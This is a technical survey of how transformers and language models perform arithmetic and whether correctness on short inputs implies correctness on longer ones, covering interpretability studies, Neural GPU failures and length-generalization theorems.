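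Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models use the same arithmetic mechanisms in many settings. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama-3 models on the same problems written as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form and failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

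In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds six and eight to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary addition, and then turns 14 into February, rather than counting around a cycle of twelve.

These results are evidence against the view that models learn a separate method for every kind of question. But they concern small numbers, and a method that carries over from equations to word problems may not carry over from three-digit numbers to thirty-digit ones. Naganna and colleagues, for example, used only answers from 0 to 999. Their repairs also imply that a model can have the neurons a problem requires and still fail to activate them correctly when the problem looks different.

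### Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built a copy of the model that replaced the neurons with 30 million features, units that each usually respond to one recognizable pattern. They then traced which features led to the answer.

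The calculation follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum, combining features for "near 36" and "near 60" into one for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path uses a memorized table, as most people do for one-digit sums. It would work for numbers of any length, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The estimate, however, is tied to size. The two paths together give the right answer only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, because otherwise another number with the same last digit is closer. For a sum of 95, the estimate can be off by at most about 5%. For 3,612 + 5,947 = 9,559, it would have to be accurate to about 0.05%. The two paths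 are therefore unlikely to be enough for long numbers, and the model would need further steps to work out the middle digits.

The last-digit features are also active in contexts that do not look like arithmetic. In one text that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995. Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6-plus-9 feature was active there, because the year is the volume number plus 1959. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This experiment on the model itself is better evidence than the tracing, which relies on an imperfect copy of the model. They report that tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

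When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is column addition, but the model did not reach the answer that way. They explain that the model learns to describe arithmetic from descriptions in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a different process. A tester should therefore not take such a description as evidence that the model uses a uniform procedure.

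### Right on 2 × 2, wrong on the same product with zeros in front

The clearest case of a network that is right on a short input and wrong on a longer version of it predates these language models. It is the Neural GPU, a recurrent network for learning algorithms that Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It applies the same few layers once for each input symbol, so it takes more steps on longer problems and does not run out of layers as a transformer can. Kaiser and Sutskever reported that it learned binary multiplication and made no errors on numbers much longer than those it had trained on, up to about 2,000 bits, the limit of their software.

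Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) extended this to decimal multiplication in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. Their best networks got every digit right on more than 99% of random products of two 100-digit numbers. The networks also answered 2 × 2 correctly, but when each 2 had 99 zeros in front, one network gave a string of stray digits instead of 4. In this form, it also got 2 × 1, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 wrong, though it got 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right. Another network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they had zeros in front.

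Shrinking a failing input usually works for hand-written code, but here deleting the zeros leaves 2 × 2, which the network gets right. The network uses the same weights in both cases, but runs a few steps on the short form and about 200 on the long one. Price and colleagues do not say why the extra steps produce stray digits. Small errors may build up, as they do in the LSTM counters that drift.

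Random tests on long numbers did not reveal the problem either. Kaiser and Sutskever allowed leading zeros in training so that they could pad numbers of different lengths to the same size. But a random 100-digit string starts with 99 zeros about once in 10⁹⁹ tries, so the network had almost certainly never received such an input. Networks that differed only in their random starting point failed on different padded products, so averaging the outputs of several networks removes these errors.

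Averaging does not fix a second weakness, long chains of carries. In 9,999,999 + 1, the carry passes through seven digits. In random decimal addition, the chance that a carry passes through *k* digits is about 10⁻ᵏ, so random training and test problems rarely include a long chain. Most of the decimal networks became unreliable beyond about six digits of carrying. Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit but did not remove it. Networks trained on carries of up to 20 digits usually got those right but failed at 30.

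Price and colleagues trained the same decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and measured how long a carry could be before each network was wrong more than half the time. The limit was between seven and nine digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 digits for 5.5%. The best network's limit was 112 digits. The researchers roughly extrapolated that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts.

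A carrying mistake in a hand-written adder would show up with two-digit numbers, but in most of these networks it shows up only with numbers of seven digits or more. Checking every pair of numbers up to six digits would take 10¹² tests and still miss it. A tester who knows how addition works could find it with a few sums like 9,999,999 + 1, because the flaw depends on the length of the carry chain and not on the other digits.

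*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) describes a revised design trained on products of five-digit decimal numbers. After training, two of five networks got more than 99% of products of 50-digit numbers right. The earlier networks scored similarly on random numbers but still failed on padded numbers and long carries, so this score does not show that the new design fixed those failures. Research on learned arithmetic has since moved mostly to transformers, which still make errors on long numbers and carries.

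### Carries and long numbers in language models

A language model usually writes a sum from left to right, so it has to predict a carry before it has worked out the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that language models do this with a heuristic that uses only the next pair of digits. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer is 3 without a carry and 4 with one. The next pair, 4 and 5, adds up to 9, so the heuristic predicts no carry. But 7 + 5 carries a 1 into that column, which raises its total to 10, so the correct answer is 402.

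The heuristic works fairly well for two numbers because cases like this are uncommon. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less and never produce a carry, and 45 add up to 10 or more and always do. The carry depends on the digits further right only for the 10 pairs that add up to 9. With four numbers, a carry of up to 3 can arrive from the right, so the next column leaves the carry uncertain in about 30% of cases. Accuracy does fall as the model adds more numbers. Size here means how many numbers the model adds, and good results on sums of two numbers are weak evidence about sums of four.

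Leading models from 2025 had similar trouble with long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), every frontier model tested did badly at adding two numbers as the numbers grew longer. The models often shifted one number by a digit or more before adding, or got a borderline carry wrong, for instance by carrying when two digits add up to 9. These two kinds of error made up 87.9% of the mistakes for Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% for GPT-5.

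Errors on borderline carries behave like a flaw in a uniform procedure. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong independently with probability *p*, its chance of solving a problem that has *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and this formula largely fits the data. In random numbers, 19 of every 100 pairs of digits are borderline, meaning they add up to 9 or 10. With *p* at 1%, the formula predicts about 96% accuracy on 20-digit numbers and 68% on 200-digit numbers. The method is the same at both lengths, and a few hundred short problems would expose the flaw.

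Shifting errors, by contrast, often come and go at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, probably because many models read several digits as one token. If a token holds up to three digits, a number whose length is a multiple of three splits evenly, and other lengths leave one or two digits over. Accuracy can then fall at one length and recover at a longer one. Testing only lengths 3, 6 and 9 could miss the errors entirely, but testing every length from 1 to 9 would cover each kind of split three times.

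## Can agreement on short inputs guarantee agreement on long ones?

If two transformers round all their numbers to a fixed format and agree on every input up to a certain length, they must agree on every input. But testing every input up to that length is infeasible for all but tiny networks, and for slightly more powerful transformers no method can calculate the length.

These results are the closest transformer equivalent of the theorem about finite automata, which says that two machines always agree if they agree on every input up to length *m* + *n* − 2. For transformers, length complexity takes the place of *m* + *n* − 2. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines it for a collection of procedures as the smallest length *N* such that any two different procedures in the collection give different answers on some input of length *N* or less. If a network and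 a correct procedure both belong to the collection, and the network is right on every input up to length *N*, then it is right on all inputs, so the downward inference holds at a scope of *N*.

Every finite collection has a length complexity *N*, because any two different procedures in it first differ at some input length, and *N* is the largest of these lengths. An infinite collection has none, so theorems of this kind limit the size of the procedures and describe how fast *N* grows as that limit increases.

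If a learner's training examples are all shorter than *N*, some pair of procedures in the collection gives the same answers on every input that short, so the learner can't know which of the two is right.

### Programs that count

Most of the theorems about transformers concern C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program computes true or false values at every position of a sequence. It can test which symbol is at the position, combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and count how many positions so far satisfy a condition. It can also add and subtract counts and compare the result with a constant. The program accepts a sequence if its final condition is true at the last position.

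Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep. In plain words, it is:

```
opens  = number of ( so far
closes = number of ) so far
within = opens − closes is at least 0 and at most 4
always = within was true at every position so far
accept = always and opens equals closes
```

On `(()())`, the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 after each successive character, so the program accepts. On `())(`, the difference is 1, 0, −1, 0. The counts are equal at the end, but the program rejects because `within` is false at the third position, where the difference is negative. The program has depth two because `always` counts the positions where `within` failed, and `within` itself depends on counts. Each level of counting takes one transformer layer.

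The length of the sequence does not appear in the program, but the constant 4 affects how long the tests must be. Programs with limits of 4 and 5 first disagree on a sequence of 10 symbols, five opening brackets followed by five closing ones. Programs with limits of 1,000 and 1,001 first disagree at 2,002 symbols. As with the stack slots in TimSort, the scope must exceed the constant.

C-RASP is a good predictor of which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework based on it the most predictive one known.

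### A guarantee without a length

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that an ideal learner eventually generalizes to longer inputs on every task that a C-RASP program can solve. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), this guarantee covers transformers without position information, and also those with learned position vectors if C-RASP is extended with some operations on positions.

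The ideal learner works as follows. For each length *n*, it considers all transformers that can read inputs of up to *n* symbols and keeps those that are right on every input of up to *n*/2 symbols. From these it picks one with a penalty within 1/*n* of the lowest possible. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of bits in each weight and the size of the weights. It also includes a term for attention scores that depend only on position,

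Σⱼ (**p**₁ᵀ**K**ᵀ**Q** **p**ⱼ)²,

where **p**ⱼ is the vector for position *j*, and **K** and **Q** are the weights that a head uses to compare positions. This term discourages heads from attending by accident to pairs of positions so far apart that they never occur together in training.

Huang and colleagues prove that once *n* exceeds some length *N*₀, the chosen transformer is always right on inputs up to length *n*, although the learner checked it only up to *n*/2. Since a single procedure solves the task at every length, the lowest penalty never exceeds some fixed value. Infinitely many weight settings stay within that value, because the penalty doesn't limit how many numbers the transformer uses per position. But these settings carry out only finitely many different procedures. Each wrong procedure makes its first mistake at some finite length, so once *n*/2 exceeds all these lengths,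 only correct procedures remain.

The theorem does not give a value for *N*₀, so an engineer who has checked a network up to length 1,000 cannot tell whether that is far above *N*₀ or far below it.

Experiments with real training suggest that such thresholds exist. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Nogueira and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 3 billion weights. Models trained on 15-digit addition could not add 20-digit numbers, but models trained on 30 digits had some success with 60. Adding more training data beyond a certain amount made little difference.

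### When can anyone calculate the length?

Chen and colleagues prove that, for procedures of any kind, a computable bound on length complexity exists exactly when some method can decide whether any two descriptions specify the same procedure.

Suppose first that someone has a computable bound. To decide whether two procedures are equivalent, they calculate the bound from the size of the procedures' descriptions and run both on every input up to that length. If the outputs always match, the procedures are equivalent.

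Now suppose someone has a method for deciding equivalence. There are finitely many descriptions up to a given size, so they can list all the pairs and use the method to discard the equivalent ones. For each remaining pair, they try longer and longer inputs until the two procedures differ, which is certain to happen. The longest input they need is the length complexity.

This rules out a computable bound for some common kinds of description, such as the context-free grammars often used to define the syntax of programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether any two of these grammars generate the same strings. A tester therefore has no general way to calculate the length up to which strings must be compared, although a sufficient length exists for every size of grammar.

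### One and two layers

For some very shallow C-RASP programs, Chen and colleagues do find a bound. Their one-layer programs read a sequence of *n* 0s and 1s and accept it if

*a* × (number of 1s) − *b* × *n* − *d* > 0,

where *a*, *b* and *d* are whole numbers between −*T* and *T*, and *a* is positive. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0, the program accepts sequences in which more than half the symbols are 1s. The length complexity of these programs grows at most in proportion to *T*².

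In their two-layer programs, the first layer has *K* heads. At every position, each head tests whether the share of 1s so far exceeds a fixed fraction. The second layer counts how often each test succeeded and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of the length. For example, one program accepts a sequence if 1s were in the majority at more than a third of its positions. The bound on length is now *T* to a power proportional to *K*. If that power were exactly *K*, ten heads and constants up to 10 would give a bound of 10 billion.

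The proof treats a sequence as a path and uses the share of positions at which each test succeeds. For any two programs that differ, some combinations of shares make one accept and the other reject. The region of such combinations can't be arbitrarily thin, because the constants are whole numbers of limited size. Sequences of bounded length can approximate any combination of shares closely enough that one falls inside the region, and the two programs disagree on that sequence.

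Izzo and colleagues show that if two one-layer transformers differ by at most ε on all inputs up to some length *N*, they differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε on every input. Their proof replaces a long input with a short one that produces nearly the same output. This works because the output of one layer depends roughly on the proportions of the different symbols among the positions that receive the most attention. For example, an input of a million symbols, 30% of them a's, has nearly the same effect as a much shorter input with 30% a's. Since the two transformers nearly agree on the short input, they also nearly agree on the long one.

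The length *N* in this theorem is proportional to the larger of two quantities,

2^(*p*/γ) and *L*²Δ⁷*s*⁶τ²/ε².

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. In the other quantity, *L* measures the size of the weights, *s* is the number of symbols, Δ is the distance after which position vectors repeat, and τ is how far back position-based scores reach. With 10 bits, 2^(*p*/γ) is 1,024 for a gap of 1 and about a million for a gap of 0.5. The factor *s*⁶ alone is 15.6 billion for 50 symbols.

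For two-layer transformers, Izzo and colleagues assume no rounding, and the required length grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. In their experiments with small trained networks, the error levelled off as the test inputs got longer, and at a lower value after training on longer inputs. These results are broadly consistent with the theorems but do not test their numerical bounds.

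A tester also usually wants two networks to give the same answer, which approximate agreement doesn't guarantee. A network might decide whether a's outnumber b's by averaging the symbols, counting each a as 1 and each b as −1. With 501 a's and 500 b's, the average is only about 0.001, so two networks whose averages always agree to within 0.01 could still give opposite answers.

### Why two layers can already be too many

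Yang and colleagues prove that C-RASP as a whole has no computable bound, even for programs of depth two, by showing that such programs can express Diophantine equations, whose unknowns are whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no general method can decide whether such an equation has a solution.

Any of these equations breaks down into steps of the form *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* × *y* = *z*. A string can stand for a solution if the number of x's in it is the value of *x*, the number of y's is the value of *y*, and so on. For the first two kinds of step, the program only has to compare counts. For multiplication, it accepts strings built like this one, which stands for 2 × 3 = 6:

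xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The spaces are only for the reader. The string has two x's, three y's and six z's. The program has to check that each block of z's has as many symbols as there are x's, but a C-RASP count covers the whole string so far, not just the latest block. The capital letters solve this. At each y, the program requires that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At the second y, for instance, there have been four z's and two Z's, so the difference of two is the size of the latest block. At each Y, it requires equal numbers of z's and Z's, which resets the difference to zero. Further comparisons keep the letters in the right order.

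Yang and colleagues then join the strings for all the steps, with a separator between them, and add conditions that force each unknown to have the same value in every part. The resulting program accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. If a bound on length complexity were computable, we could find out whether the equation has a solution by testing whether this program and one that rejects everything agree on all strings up to the bound. No method can do that for every equation, so no computable bound exists.

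The equation *x*² = 61*y*² + 1 shows how long an input may have to be before two programs disagree. Its smallest whole-number solution with *y* at least 1 has *x* = 1,766,319,049. A string for this solution needs at least *x*² symbols, which is more than 3 × 10¹⁸. On every shorter string, the program for this equation gives the same answer as a program that always rejects. All its constants are small, unlike those of a bracket program with a limit of 1,000.

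The theorem applies to transformers that round their numbers between layers but not inside attention, because these recognize exactly the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs. It is consistent with the bounds for two layers. Chen and colleagues leave out constants such as the 4 in the bracket program, and Yang and colleagues prove that their two-layer programs cannot limit the depth of brackets. Izzo and colleagues allow only calculations that change gradually with their inputs, but simulating a C-RASP program seems to need sudden jumps.

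The theorem rules out a general formula that gives, for each network size, a test length sufficient for every pair of two-layer transformers of that size. It does not imply that every pair needs very long tests. Training may not tend to produce networks that encode equations, but a tester who relies on this needs evidence about what training produces, because network size alone does not establish it.

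### Transformers that round everything

Real computers also round the numbers inside attention, which makes a transformer weaker and easier to check. The corresponding C-RASP program can count only up to a fixed threshold, so it can tell whether there have been at least three a's but cannot compare two counts that can both grow without limit. Yang and colleagues show that the length complexity of these transformers is computable and grows exponentially with the size of the network.

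They also show that the exponential growth is unavoidable. A one-layer transformer with *p* bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. On all strings shorter than 2ᵖ symbols (65,536 with 16 bits), it agrees with a transformer that rejects everything.

The upper bound comes from rewriting thresholds as nested conditions. "At least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with another a before it, and another before that". If a rewritten formula accepts at least one string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the rewritten formula's size. But a threshold of a million takes only 20 bits to store and a million nested steps to rewrite, so the bound is exponential in the size of the original formula.

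A long witness may still have a short description. For example, a string of 65,536 a's can be written as "a, 65,536 times". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* uses such compressed forms and proves that the required length is polynomial when measured by the compressed string. This suggests choosing tests by the length of their description, which would include some very long but regular inputs, though the network must still read each of them in full.

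### A scope that follows from the size of the network

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit formula for a length *C* such that if two transformers agree on every word up to length *C*, they agree on all words. The result applies to transformers that round every number to a fixed format and have no position encodings.

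Suppose that the network under test has *L* layers, *D* numbers per position and *d* numbers per head, and that the specification is a transformer with *L*′, *D*′ and *d*′, none of them larger. The format can represent *q* different values, and there are *s* symbols. Then *C* is the smaller of

*C*₀ = *r*(*L* *D* *q*^(*d* + 1) + *L*′*D*′*q*^(*d*′ + 1)) + 1

and

*C*₁ = (*rL* + *s*)! / ((*rL*)! *s*!).

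The constant *r* depends on the number format. It is the number of equal positive values whose sum is certain to overflow, so it is at least 2. Copies beyond the first *r* don't change an attention head's result.

The proof combines the two transformers into one automaton that reads a word and tracks whether their outputs have ever differed. Once a transformer of this kind has recorded that some pattern occurred earlier in the word, that record is permanent. The automaton can therefore never return to a state it has left, so its only loops lead from a state back to itself. Henry and colleagues show that the longest path through distinct states has at most *C* steps, so the automaton changes state at most *C* times on any word.

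If the two transformers disagree on a long word, deleting every symbol that left the automaton's state unchanged gives a word of at most *C* symbols. The automaton makes the same state changes on this shorter word and ends in the same state, so the transformers still disagree. The same deletion step worked for the faulty loop and for pairs of automata.

Henry and colleagues give an example with two rules for accepting words. The first accepts a word that starts with an a and has a b later. The second also requires another a after the b. On aaaab, the first rule accepts and the second does not. Only the first a and the b change the state, so deleting the other a's leaves ab, the shortest word on which the rules disagree.

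The table shows what *C*₁ comes to for a few sizes. In the fifth row *r* is 1, for illustration only.

| Layers | Symbols | *r* | *C*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 153 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 43,758 |
| 12 | 50 | 1 | about 2 × 10¹² |
| 12 | 50 | 2 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |

A complete check is feasible in the first two rows. With two layers, two symbols and *r* = 2, it requires testing 65,534 words. At *r* = 8, it would require about 2 × 10⁴⁶. With 12 layers and 50 symbols, a single word of the required length is too long to feed to a network. The fifth row understates the bound because *r* cannot be 1.

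For ordinary number formats, *r* is far larger. The largest number in the standard 16-bit format is 65,504, so it takes more than 65,000 ones to overflow a sum that is rounded only at the end. With 12 layers and 50 symbols, *C*₁ would then be about 10²³⁰. The other bound, *C*₀, is also too large to help. If each head uses 64 numbers and the format has only 16 different values, *C*₀ contains the factor 16⁶⁵, or about 10⁷⁸.

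Henry and colleagues say that their bounds do not give realistic numbers for particular networks. A better proof could lower the bounds, but the researchers show that any valid bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of values in the format.

### Why random tests at length *C* are too few

If a tester cannot run every word up to length *C* and tries a random sample instead, the sample can miss a flaw that is common in longer words. Suppose a network over a two-symbol alphabet should reject every word but accepts any word with at least 15 a's. At length 15, it wrongly accepts only one word in 32,768, the one made entirely of a's. A random sample of a thousand words of that length would include that word about 3% of the time. At length 30, the network wrongly accepts 57% of words.

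If each of the *C* steps along the automaton's longest path needs one particular symbol out of *s*, a random word of length *C* completes the path with probability 1/*s*^*C*. Henry and colleagues show that a sample at this length may have to be *s*^*C* times as large as one at much greater lengths. There are only *s*^*C* words of length *C*, so sampling then takes no less work than checking them all. With 50 symbols and a path of 10 steps, the factor is about 10¹⁷. At length *s* × *C*, here 500 symbols, the factor is at most two.

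A version of the theorem also holds for transformers that agree on most words. With an alphabet of two symbols and *C* = 15, if two transformers agree on at least 99% of random words of up to 65 symbols, they agree on more than 97% of random words up to any greater length. Testing about 300 random words and finding no disagreement would support the 99% figure at the usual 95% confidence level. The complete check takes 65,534 words, though those words are shorter.

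Random testing takes less computation, but it can miss a systematic flaw in the remaining 3% of words. For example, random tests will almost never catch a network that fails only on words beginning with twenty a's, just as they missed the Neural GPU's failures on long carries. If the theorem covers the network, checking every word up to length *C* would find such a flaw, however rare it is.

### What the bounds allow a tester to do

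The theorem requires a specification that is itself a fixed-precision transformer without position encodings, which rules out many ordinary tasks. Because of rounding, no such transformer can decide at every length whether a's outnumber b's. According to Henry and colleagues, the same is true of brackets with limited nesting, so no transformer in this class is equivalent to the depth-four program. A fixed-precision network trained on either task must fail on some long input, however well it does on short ones. Yet transformers trained on these tasks have been right on nearly all test inputs of up to 150 symbols. For such tasks, a tester can ask only up to what length the network stays correct.

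Even the question "was the previous symbol an a?" is outside the class, because the answer can switch back and forth while the automaton in the proof can never return to a state it has left. Transformers normally get this information from position encodings, which Henry and colleagues approximate with extra heads that can only look at the last *W* positions. With these heads, the bound *C*₁ no longer applies, and *C*₀ grows by a factor of *WL* + 1, which is 13 for 12 layers that look one place back. Their result does not cover learned position vectors or rotary positions, so it does not apply to most current language models.

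Both transformers must also give the same output at every position of every word up to length *C*. If even one word is untested, the conclusion is unproved. Testing every word is feasible for a small network with low-precision numbers, few symbols and a suitable task, and if the outputs all match, the result is a proof like the one the theorem about automata provides for code.

For larger networks, the theorems are more useful as advice on choosing tests. A few random words several times longer than the suspected threshold are a better test than a great many short ones, and very long, regular inputs can reach thresholds that random words of any practical length would miss. Yang and colleagues suggest that trained transformers may eventually fail on long inputs because the examples needed to identify the right procedure are too long to train on.

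A tester can also reduce the scope by learning more about the particular network. The bounds allow for the worst network of a given size, and most may be much simpler. A correct automaton for brackets nested up to four deep needs six states, one for each depth from zero to four and one for rejection. If the tester could prove that a trained network behaves like an automaton with at most 20 states, the older theorem would give a scope of 20 + 6 − 2 = 24. The tester could then check every bracket sequence up to that length, about 34 million in all. Proving the limit of 20 states is hard because tests on short inputs cannot establish it.

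## Does training favour one general procedure over many special cases?

If training reliably produced simple networks, a tester could assume that a modest scope is enough without proving that each network is simple. Training often finds one procedure that works for every input length, mainly when a transformer can carry it out in a few steps and the training examples rule out simpler but wrong rules. But it doesn't do so reliably, since two runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce one network that works on much longer inputs and another that fails on them.

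### Counting weight settings

One argument that training favours general procedures is that more weight settings implement them. Suppose each weight has *q* possible values, and a procedure works whenever *m* particular weights have the right values, whatever the others are. Then a fraction *q*^−*m* of all weight settings implement it. If another procedure needs ten more weights to have the right values, its fraction is *q*¹⁰ times smaller, or about a trillion times smaller when *q* is 16. A general procedure that the network stores once should fix fewer weights than a separate method for every input length, so a random search would probably find it first.

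Henry and colleagues, whose theorem gives a sufficient scope for some transformers, also study a learner that searches this way. It is called Guess and Check, and it draws random weights until a setting gives the right answer on every training example. The number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to

*B* = *L*′*D*′² + *DD*′(*L* + *L*′) + *sD*.

*L* is the network's number of layers and *D* is how many numbers it uses per position. *L*′ and *D*′ are the same quantities for the smaller transformer that defines the task, and *s* is the number of symbols. For a learner that may return any setting that fits, *B* is *LD*² + *sD*. Take a network with four layers and 256 numbers per position, two symbols, and a task that needs one layer and 16 numbers per position. *B* is then about 21,000 for the learner that prefers common settings and 263,000 for the learner that may return any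 setting that fits. Leaving constant factors aside, the preference for common settings cuts the number of examples by a factor of about 12.

Henry and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on tasks of increasing complexity. As the argument predicts, more complex tasks needed more and longer examples, while the size of the trained network made relatively little difference. However, they call Guess and Check an imperfect proxy for how real training chooses among solutions.

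The argument is weaker for inputs longer than the training examples. The unit discussed earlier outputs max(0, *n* − 40) at position *n*, so it outputs zero throughout any input of up to 40 symbols. A random search on such inputs accepts any values for the weights leading out of that unit, and most of those values would change the answers at some greater length. The common settings are therefore simple up to length 40 but may not be simple beyond it. The transformers in Henry and colleagues' theorem have no position numbers, so they cannot contain this unit.

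### The shortest program that fits

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, by Hattie Zhou and colleagues at Apple, proposes a version of the simplicity argument specific to transformers. Their RASP conjecture says that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length. The solution must have a short program in RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP. The training examples must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

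RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could carry out in principle but would struggle to learn. It has no loops and uses only small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions. For example, it can't halve a position number, because position vectors that allow halving on 20 positions would probably not allow it on 50.

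Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on four tasks for which they could write a short program and three for which they could not. They shifted the examples to different positions so that training would update every position vector.

| Task | Short program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to 50, near perfect at 100 |
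| Most frequent of 52 symbols | Yes | Trained up to 10, right on half of inputs at 60 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | Yes | Trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | Trained up to 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | No | Fails |
| Addition | No | At chance from 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | No | At chance from 5 extra tokens |

These results fit the conjecture, but earlier studies had already found several of them, so they are a weak test of it. A better test is one where the conjecture and a rival theory predict different outcomes. In one such experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a network could ignore them and still be right every time. They then tested the transformer on inputs whose only 0 was among those five bits, and it was right on all of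 them.

Under the rival theory, transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, which would ignore the last five bits. A RASP-L program can search the whole input for a 0 in one line, but would need an extra condition to skip the last five positions. Here the transformer learned the general rule even though the training data did not require it. This result depended on the special case being more complicated than the general rule.

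Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding the shortest program for a task is probably infeasible, so the conjecture depends on which programs people manage to write. It supports short tests by giving a reason to expect success on some tasks, but it doesn't predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will keep working.

### Tasks that don't fit

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* describes a counterexample to the formal version of the conjecture, which replaces RASP-L with C-RASP. The counterexample is a family of restricted parity tasks, one for each number *k*. Each task has a C-RASP program, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalize on it, but in experiments they fail even for small *k*. The paper suggests that transformers might succeed after an astronomically large number of examples. The theory would then be correct but useless for these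 tasks, so the paper sets out to calculate how much data a task requires.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) accepts that a small transformer may find a short program by chance, but does not expect a task to be easy to learn just because such a program exists. It also doubts that a short program is necessary, predicting that some ordinary transformer can learn parity, which has no short RASP-L program. Such a transformer could mostly ignore positions and average the bits in its first layer, as the parity shortcut described earlier does.

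Counting from one number to another is a less clear-cut case. It has a short program, and networks trained on it by Zhou and colleagues generalized well. But in Huang and colleagues' study of extracted programs, only one of ten counting networks was reliable at lengths 101 to 150. Their training inputs stopped at 50 symbols, and Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect counting up to 150 only after training on lengths of 60 or more. The two results may therefore be compatible, but they suggest that a network trained at a given length won't necessarily generalize, even when the task has a short program.

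### Why special cases might come first

On inputs of the lengths seen in training, a collection of special cases can be as accurate as a general procedure, and training may reach it sooner. Training works in small steps, and a heuristic that is right for some inputs reduces the error as soon as it appears, whereas the parts of a general procedure may be useless until they are all in place. For example, neither of the two layers of an induction head helps much with copying on its own.

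The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B fit this account, because they did not replace an earlier general procedure.

Addition written from left to right is an even clearer case, because long carries are rare in random numbers and a rule that looks only a few digits ahead is nearly always right. When Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on random sums, with labels for lining up the digits, the networks handled longer random sums but failed completely on sums with carry chains longer than those in training.

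They then changed the training data to make every length of carry chain equally common, and the networks generalized to long numbers even when the carry ran through every digit. Because the network design and the task stayed the same, this supports the third condition of the conjecture, that training settles on a shortcut if the examples allow one.

### Must special cases run out?

Sun argues that a model that learns a different algorithm for each input length must fail past some length, because its capacity is finite. This is right if the algorithms share nothing. A model with a billion weights that used 1,000 for each length would run out of weights after a million lengths. If the algorithms share parts, the limit is higher. If one rule produces the right algorithm for every length, the model has a general procedure and the argument no longer applies.

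We can't tell from this argument at what length the model fails, because that depends on how many weights each algorithm needs. The model will probably fail before it runs out of weights, since training provides algorithms only for the lengths in its examples. A model trained on lengths up to 40 could fail at 41 even if it had enough weights for a million more algorithms. Tests on short inputs wouldn't reveal this, because the algorithms for lengths 1 to 10 work equally well whether or not the model has one for length 41.

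A network that compares the numbers of a's and b's by averaging uses one procedure for every input, but rounding makes it fail once the input is long enough. Eventual failure therefore doesn't show whether a network learned one general procedure or many special cases.

Finite capacity is a reason to train on many input lengths. If a general procedure takes 10,000 weights and a special case for each length takes 300, the special cases take fewer weights in total for up to 33 lengths and more from 34 onwards. These numbers are only illustrative, and real special cases probably share parts. But the number of weights needed for special cases should rise with the range of training lengths, while the number needed for a general procedure stays about the same.

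### Longer training examples

Experiments since at least 2021 have found that longer training examples help, as they did for Nogueira and colleagues' addition models. In Zhou and colleagues' counting task, networks trained on longer sequences could handle sequences further beyond their training length. Networks trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all.

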